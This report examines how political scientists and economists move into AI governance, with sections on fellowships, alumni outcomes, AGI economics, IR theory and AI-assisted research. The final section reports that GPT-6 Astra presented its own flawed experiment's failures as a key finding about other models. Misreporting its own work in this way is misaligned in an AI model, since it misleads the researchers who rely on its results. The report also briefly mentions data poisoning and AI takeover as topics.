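In the original version, GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, fellows chose their own projects with a mentor's help. They could, for example, organise an event or plan communications for a new organisation. For the following winter, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, GovAI and its partners propose the projects. The summer partners included the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Fellows lose some freedom under the new arrangement, but they work on something a possible employer wants done.

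Researchers who want to change careers may also apply. GovAI now tells people who want to communicate research to policymakers to choose the Research Track, because its researchers do that themselves. It therefore still expects a political scientist who hopes to influence a ministry to produce analysis.

Michael Bennett is a scholar who moved into one of these other jobs. He has a PhD in politics and spent a decade as a political philosopher, according to GovAI's profile *Michael Bennett*. As a Winter Fellow in early 2026, he studied the political consequences of AI's disruption of the British labour market, and he now helps run the London fellowships. His boss, Valerie Belu, the director of talent, has an Oxford doctorate in politics and used to lecture there, so some political scientists now recruit for the field themselves.

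### People who crossed over

Dafoe, a political scientist, has moved a long way from his original subject. The Oxford Martin School says he taught the final course in statistical methods for political science doctoral students at Yale. In 2020 he was the lead author of a paper on "cooperative AI", which concerns how AI systems can work well with people and with each other. Six of his seven co-authors were at DeepMind, GovAI reports, and the idea led to a $15 million foundation. Dafoe later joined the company, now called Google DeepMind. In a July 2024 biography in *Select Recorded Talks*, he described overseeing strategy and policy, measures to reduce risk, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which might otherwise have been left to engineers.

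Baobao Zhang stayed much closer to political science. While studying Americans' opinions of AI, she also worked with Dafoe and Sophia Hatz on survey experiments about provocation between states, so she could use many of the same skills on both subjects. She also wrote for wider audiences, for example in a *New York Times* op-ed set in 2043. She is now an associate professor of political science at Syracuse University, according to GovAI's *Team* page, and in 2025 she and Hatz helped write a study of what local US officials think about AI. Her career suggests that a social scientist can contribute to AI governance for years without leaving an ordinary academic department.

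Jade Leung moved from academia to industry and then to government. According to GovAI, her 2019 doctoral thesis, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, examined how control over aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography changed as each technology matured. She helped found and lead GovAI, then worked for OpenAI. She is now chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI.

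Ben Garfinkel moved in the opposite direction. He took degrees in physics and in mathematics and philosophy at Yale before a doctorate in international relations at Oxford. He joined GovAI as a doctoral scholar in 2019 and is now its executive director. With Dafoe, he used simple models of invasions and cyberattacks to study who gains when both sides invest more. They found that the attacker gains at low levels of investment and the defender at high levels. This is a traditional question in international relations, but his earlier training probably made the modelling easier.

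Jeffrey Ding specialised in China, and by the end of 2019 had over 6,000 subscribers to the *ChinAI* newsletter and had testified to the US Congress about Chinese AI. Ding has since become an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University and sits on GovAI's board. Few people in the field could do this work in 2019, so it isn't surprising that GovAI now asks for China specialists.

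Robert Trager was already an established scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles when he visited GovAI in 2019. The next year he became a visiting senior fellow, as did Joslyn Barnhart, another political scientist. Both were writing with Dafoe about women's suffrage and peace between democracies, so an existing collaboration probably drew them in. GovAI now lists Trager as its lead on international governance and Barnhart as a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. Trager also trains people from technical backgrounds. After its 2024 fellowship, IAPS reported that Vinay Hiremath, a former software engineer, was joining GovAI to work on international policy under Trager.

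Personal invitations can reach people whom a fellowship would miss, since few professors can spend three months in another city for £12,000. Other visitors in 2019 included Sarah Kreps, who later co-edited the volume on the AGI race, and the economist Anton Korinek, whom GovAI listed as an affiliate the following year. James Fearon spoke at a workshop on cooperative AI that GovAI helped organise in 2020, five years before his chapter on AGI appeared. These scholars might well have turned to AI anyway. But a visit or a workshop costs very little, and if it changes what one senior professor studies, it may also affect what their students study.

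### The economists arrive

GovAI's early staff and fellows included many students of politics, but it has recently hired several economists. Karthik Tadepalli, who has an economics PhD from Berkeley, is interested in designing economic evaluations for AI models and in how AI will affect growth in developing countries, according to GovAI's profile *Karthik Tadepalli*. Bharat Chandar, a labour economist, is now a research fellow. At Stanford he worked with Erik Brynjolfsson and Ruyu Chen to track entry-level employment in jobs exposed to AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's profile *Bharat Chandar*.

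Technology companies want this expertise too. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute has senior fellows including Edoardo Maria Acabbi, an assistant professor at the University of Mannheim. Acabbi models how shortages of computing power and energy affect which firms adopt AI and how quickly labour markets adjust.

Dafoe had to give up most of his earlier research to work on AI, but these economists have given up much less because AI has become an important part of what labour economists and macroeconomists already study. That makes them easier to recruit, but it also means many would study AI's effects on work without encouragement from the AI governance field.

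### What happens to the alumni

GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni are in a longer-term AI governance role a year after their fellowship. Most of the rest are in graduate education, temporary jobs or other fields, which in GovAI's count include AI safety more broadly.

Christopher Clay's estimate in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is higher. Clay collected 647 profiles of current fellows and alumni from nine programmes, including 118 from GovAI, and found that around 80% were working in AI safety. The two figures are compatible because Clay counted people in the wider field and didn't require a longer-term post. Much of the sample also came from technical programmes, including 218 people from MATS, the largest.

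Clay produced the 80% figure quickly, using AI tools and a subjective judgement of what counted as AI safety, and calls it "directional". The estimate is probably too high because the profiles came from LinkedIn, where people who have left a field have less reason to list a fellowship in it. Clay has not yet analysed whether economists or political scientists fare differently from computer scientists.

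Clay found that 24 of the 118 GovAI fellows had done another of these fellowships or a similar one, 15 beforehand and 12 afterwards (some did both). So most had come from outside the usual series of AI safety programmes, which is encouraging if the aim is to bring in new people. Some who do a second fellowship may need six months to change careers instead of three.

The individual careers are even weaker evidence of what a typical recruit can expect. A political scientist who tried AI governance for a year and went back to studying elections is unlikely to appear on GovAI's list of affiliates. The successful people also arrived early. In 2019 a capable doctoral student could join a team of seven and soon lead part of a new field, whereas someone equally capable today competes with thousands of others.

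Neither the 60% nor the 80% measures how much difference a programme made compared with what would have happened without it. GovAI selects people who are already able and interested, so many of them might have found a job in the field anyway. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who just missed out, since the two groups should be fairly similar.

Suppose that 60% of 81 fellows, or about 49 people, have governance jobs a year later. If 45% of the near misses do too, the fellowship has added about 12 people to the field. If only 10% of them do, it has added about 40.

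This comparison would understate the value of having any fellowship at all, because some near misses will have joined another one. It could also make the programme look better than it is if there are few jobs, because fellows may take posts that near misses would otherwise have filled. But a funder would learn much more from it than from the 60% figure, and with enough people could also learn whether the fellowship makes more difference to social scientists or to engineers. GovAI already has a database of its alumni's careers, but it would also have to follow some of the people it turned down.

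## Where does their training fit badly?

If two governments agreed to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model, an IR scholar could explain why each would suspect the other of cheating. But bargaining theory wouldn't help inspectors find out where each country's advanced chips are, or whether a data centre is training a new model or just running an old one.

### Questions that need an engineer

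*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) catalogues more than 30 areas with problems like these. Its guide for readers lists seven backgrounds: machine learning theory, applied machine learning, cybersecurity, cryptography, hardware engineering, software engineering, and mathematics and statistics. None of these would fit a political scientist who studies treaties, though a quantitative economist might qualify under mathematics and statistics, which leads to problems such as measuring a system's effects after release or predicting how AI will develop.

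Reuel and colleagues suggest the technical backgrounds below for three of the problems. The last column adds a related question for a social scientist.

| Technical question | Backgrounds | Related social science question |
|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors confirm where a chip is? | Cryptography, hardware engineering | How much doubt would a rival government tolerate? |
| Can they tell what a data centre is computing? | Machine learning theory, cybersecurity, cryptography, hardware and software engineering | Which secrets would companies let inspectors see? |
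| Can developers make a model that others can't modify for harmful purposes? | Machine learning theory | Who loses if developers stop publishing their models? |

In each row, the answer to the social science question is worth little if the answer to the technical one is no. For example, policymakers took up watermarking of AI-generated content while it was still unclear whether the available methods would do what they wanted or keep working as AI improved. Social scientists who design an agreement around a tool like this without asking an engineer may design something impossible.

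Still, Reuel and colleagues were writing for technical researchers and their funders, which explains why their guide leaves out everyone else. They accept that many governance problems may depend mainly on non-technical solutions, such as giving the countries that AI affects a proper part in international decisions. Even perfect tools would leave political choices about how much of one good to give up for another. Wider access to a model helps outsiders to study it but may make it less secure, and hardware that lets a government monitor the largest AI projects might also let it spy on people who use the same chips legitimately. Two of the 33 authors, Ben Garfinkel and Robert Trager, are IR scholars.

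Mixed teams are the obvious answer, and Dafoe had something similar in mind in his 2018 agenda. He called the study of the technical landscape an "essential foundation" for work on politics and institutions, and expected most researchers to engage with more than one of his three clusters. He thought getting up to speed could take several months. That may be enough time for a political scientist to learn which questions to ask about chips, but it isn't enough to learn hardware engineering.

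When engineers are scarce, there is also reason to keep them off work that other people can do, as with the memos and evaluations in the earlier example. But an office with no engineer should probably hire one before it hires a second political scientist.

### Is AI capital or labour?

Economists usually divide the inputs to production into labour (people's work) and capital (which includes machines and buildings). In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argued that these two words mislead economists about AGI. He used "AGI" to mean a combination of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remotely operated robots that could, without supervision, do what ambitious adults do, including founding companies and learning new skills.

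Jan Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) uses the example of a tractor to make the same point. A tractor increases a farmer's productivity, but it makes few decisions and can't learn a new job. AI systems might be manufactured and owned like tractors but decide and learn like farmers, so a model that treats them as ordinary capital could miss their most important feature.

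Byrnes had already set out the difficulty more carefully in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025). Economists have plenty of historical evidence for two principles. The first is that wages don't stay low when the population grows, because people find new and productive things to do. The second is that the price of a manufactured product doesn't stay high when demand for it grows, because firms build more factories and learn to make it more cheaply.

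AGI would be both a worker and a manufactured product. According to the first principle, the chips and electricity that run it should stay expensive, because there will always be more valuable work for it to do. According to the second, they should become cheap. Byrnes argues that a high price would lead manufacturers to produce more AGI as fast as they could, while a low price would lead AGI entrepreneurs to find more uses for it. Supply and demand would keep increasing each other, and the economy might grow by much more than 100% a year. Economists also believe that economies don't grow anywhere near that fast, so Byrnes thinks they have to give up one of the three beliefs.

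Byrnes's argument assumes free markets, the rule of law and no AI takeover, assumptions he himself finds highly dubious. It also leaves open what would happen to wages, which depends on whether supply or demand grows faster. But he guesses that AGI would probably cost well under $0.10 an hour to run. Even at $0.10 an hour, if AGI worked five times as fast as a person, an employer would pay the person no more than 2 cents an hour for the same work.

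Economists often answer such fears by citing comparative advantage. The slower political scientist in the earlier example still had useful work because the engineer had only one month available. Kulveit points out that this changes if the office can start another copy of the engineer. Having the engineer write a memo then costs the office only what it pays to run a copy. Comparative advantage still holds, but the wage it implies may be too low to live on.

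In the comments on Byrnes's post, one economics professor agreed with him almost entirely, but other readers thought he had misidentified the problem. They argued that most economists, like most academics in other fields, expect AI to be less capable than Byrnes does. Byrnes replied that he had no complaint about economists who understand what AGI would mean but doubt that it is coming soon. He was criticising those who have never considered the possibility of AGI, and he admitted that he might have overdone the sarcasm.

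Byrnes's claim that studying economics *causes* this blind spot is still a conjecture. He based it on conversations with economists and on their writing, and he didn't compare them with similar people who had studied something else.

Some economists don't have the blind spot. Anton Korinek, who visited GovAI in 2019, now directs an initiative on the economics of transformative AI at the University of Virginia, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. Economic models can also produce alarming results long before AI does everything. In a model by Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, wages can start to fall once AI has automated about a third of "intelligence tasks", according to notes for the podcast Justified Posteriors.

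There are also good reasons to expect slower change. One of Byrnes's critics pointed out that the scarcest input limits growth, and that AGI would need a lot of chips and electricity. Byrnes thought that people or AGIs would design their way around any shortage. The critic agreed that the problems were solvable, but expected that much of the work would have to be done one step at a time.

Quality is another obstacle. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models some of its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best model met 65% of the requirements, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. An employer who has to check everything and fix the mistakes may save little, so AI can improve a great deal before it has much effect on the economy. Once its work is good enough for a task,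 though, people may hand over the whole task fairly quickly. An economist who extrapolated from the slow period would then underestimate the change.

Kulveit advises economists to watch their assumptions, since the mathematics is usually right. A model of the economy after AGI has to make assumptions about whether AIs own property, whether their spending counts as consumption, and who enforces property rights. If an analysis depends on ten such questions, and the usual answer to each has a 60% chance of being right, Kulveit calculates that all ten will be right only 0.6% of the time. This treats the questions as independent, which they surely aren't, but the general point doesn't depend on the exact figure.

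He sees two honest ways to proceed. Economists can bring in the political and military questions that their models leave out, which requires help from other disciplines, or they can study something narrow and state clearly where the result stops applying. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk by an economist, is a limited example of the second approach. It was about growth, jobs and inequality, and the speaker admitted to having little to say on risks and alignment.

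### Theories built for states

Tom Watts's *Why International Relations Scholars Should Approach AI with Caution* is about whether existing IR theories can explain AI's effects on geopolitics. Ingvild Bode, a professor of IR in Denmark, considered a similar question in *AI Technologies and International Relations* (2024), a review of IR scholars' work on AI. She found that they had been interested in AI since the early 2000s, at first mostly because of weapons, and that much of their work still used established concepts.

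This is especially true of strategic studies, where scholars tend to take a familiar theory about the balance of power and add AI to it. Bode identifies two common views of technology in this work. In one, technology is a neutral tool and what matters is how states use it, while in the other, it develops according to its own logic and states can only adapt. Neither view gives scholars much reason to ask who decides what to build. Companies make many of those decisions, and a choice to delay or publish an AI model could affect how much power shifts between countries, but the bargaining model with two states and a prize doesn't include companies.

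In some newer research, scholars try to identify all the actors involved or look beyond the idea of an arms race. But an old concept is fine to use if it explains the case. Bode notes that scholars like to propose new concepts partly because of the demands of academic publishing, and she thinks a new concept should help us see something we would otherwise miss.

Joe Burton, in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, is more confident about the old theories. For example, IR scholars know that when one state arms itself, others may become frightened and do the same. Burton sees no reason to discard that idea for military AI. These theories are about people and institutions, and AI is still embedded in both.

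But Burton also thinks IR scholars who study AI should spend as much time reading computer science journals as IR ones. His example is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data an AI system learns from. Computer scientists have written extensively about how to do it, but Burton found almost nothing on its social and political causes and consequences. An IR scholar is well placed to study who would poison another country's data and whether the victim would treat it as spying or as an act of war, but may never hear of data poisoning without reading outside the discipline.

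Dafoe went further, warning that advanced AI could make earlier insights less relevant. How much less depends on what AI changes. Elsewhere in the agenda, he suggested that it could alter the security of nuclear retaliation, the balance between attack and defence, and the efficiency of negotiations. Scholars can account for much of this in a bargaining model by changing the chance of winning or the cost of war and recalculating the result.

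IR theory would be much less useful if AI changed the players. Bargaining models normally take preferences as given, but Kulveit worries that systems far more capable than people might alter our preferences as easily as parents alter a small child's. He also points out that competitors in a market are hard to count if they can copy themselves or merge, which would be just as much of a problem for a theory of war. IR theory is therefore probably more useful for studying the period when human leaders are still in charge, including any race to build AGI, than for studying a world that AGI has already transformed.

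### Slow careers and fast decisions

Academics can spend years on a paper, and the people who decide whether to hire or promote them usually want to see it in a respected journal of their own discipline. Governments and AI companies often need an answer within weeks. Bode remarked that new AI governance initiatives were appearing so quickly that scholars found it hard to keep track of them all. AI models change quickly too. Epoch published test results in October 2026, and by mid-November it had published results for the next versions of the leading models. A journal article that took a year to appear would describe systems that few people still used.

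Academics can avoid some of the delay by releasing work early. Reuel and colleagues first posted their paper in July 2024, and the reviewed version is dated 2025. But early release doesn't change what departments reward, and those rewards can affect the content of research as well as its speed. Kulveit suspects that the academic demand for novelty leads some economists to look for counter-intuitive conclusions and then choose a model that supports them. A minister who wants to know whether an ordinary policy will work needs a different kind of research. However, one participant in the discussion of Kulveit's post thought economics had room for unusual work, since economists already write about folklore and why people pray for rain.

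The difference in pace matters most to someone deciding whether to do a PhD. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 will finish in 2031. Dafoe wrote in the agenda that newcomers to mature fields need years to find a way to contribute, but that getting up to speed in AI governance might take several months. If that is still roughly right, a doctorate is a slow way to learn about AI.

Training in these fields may be a good way to learn methods, which go out of date slowly. Fearon's explanation of war was thirty years old when he applied it to AGI, and Baobao Zhang's training in survey experiments has been useful throughout her career. Whether to train first also depends on when someone expects transformative AI. A student who thinks it will probably arrive before 2031 has a strong reason to start working on AI governance now, as Dafoe did when he abandoned his plan to wait for tenure.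 A student who expects it in the 2040s has time to train first.

### When AI does some of the research

AI may also change which research skills are worth learning. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's staff gave six models 11 realistic tasks in an October test, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. In November, Hong (2026) reported on a new test of six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two in the title. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

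In October, Hong and colleagues found that AI models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that required judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text to work with, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. A political scientist who runs surveys would probably have spotted the problem, because they learn early to ask why some answers are missing.

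Economists whose main strength is running regressions may be losing their advantage, but those who can tell a real finding from a flaw in the experiment are still hard to replace.

AI is also making engineering work easier. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to speed up a program that gives an AI model further training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. If AI speeds up other technical work as much, a political scientist might soon be able to build a test of an AI model that would once have required an engineer, though they would still have to know whether it measured the right thing. The pilot covered only one task, and it compared two AI models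 rather than engineers and social scientists.

Good judgement may not stay scarce for long either. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) described the model as "almost" AGI, by which he meant as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He saw creativity and judgement in a video it made from a single request, though he still found important gaps. Epoch has already dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. When the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed every task, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade, about a year before a doctoral student who started in 2026 would graduate.
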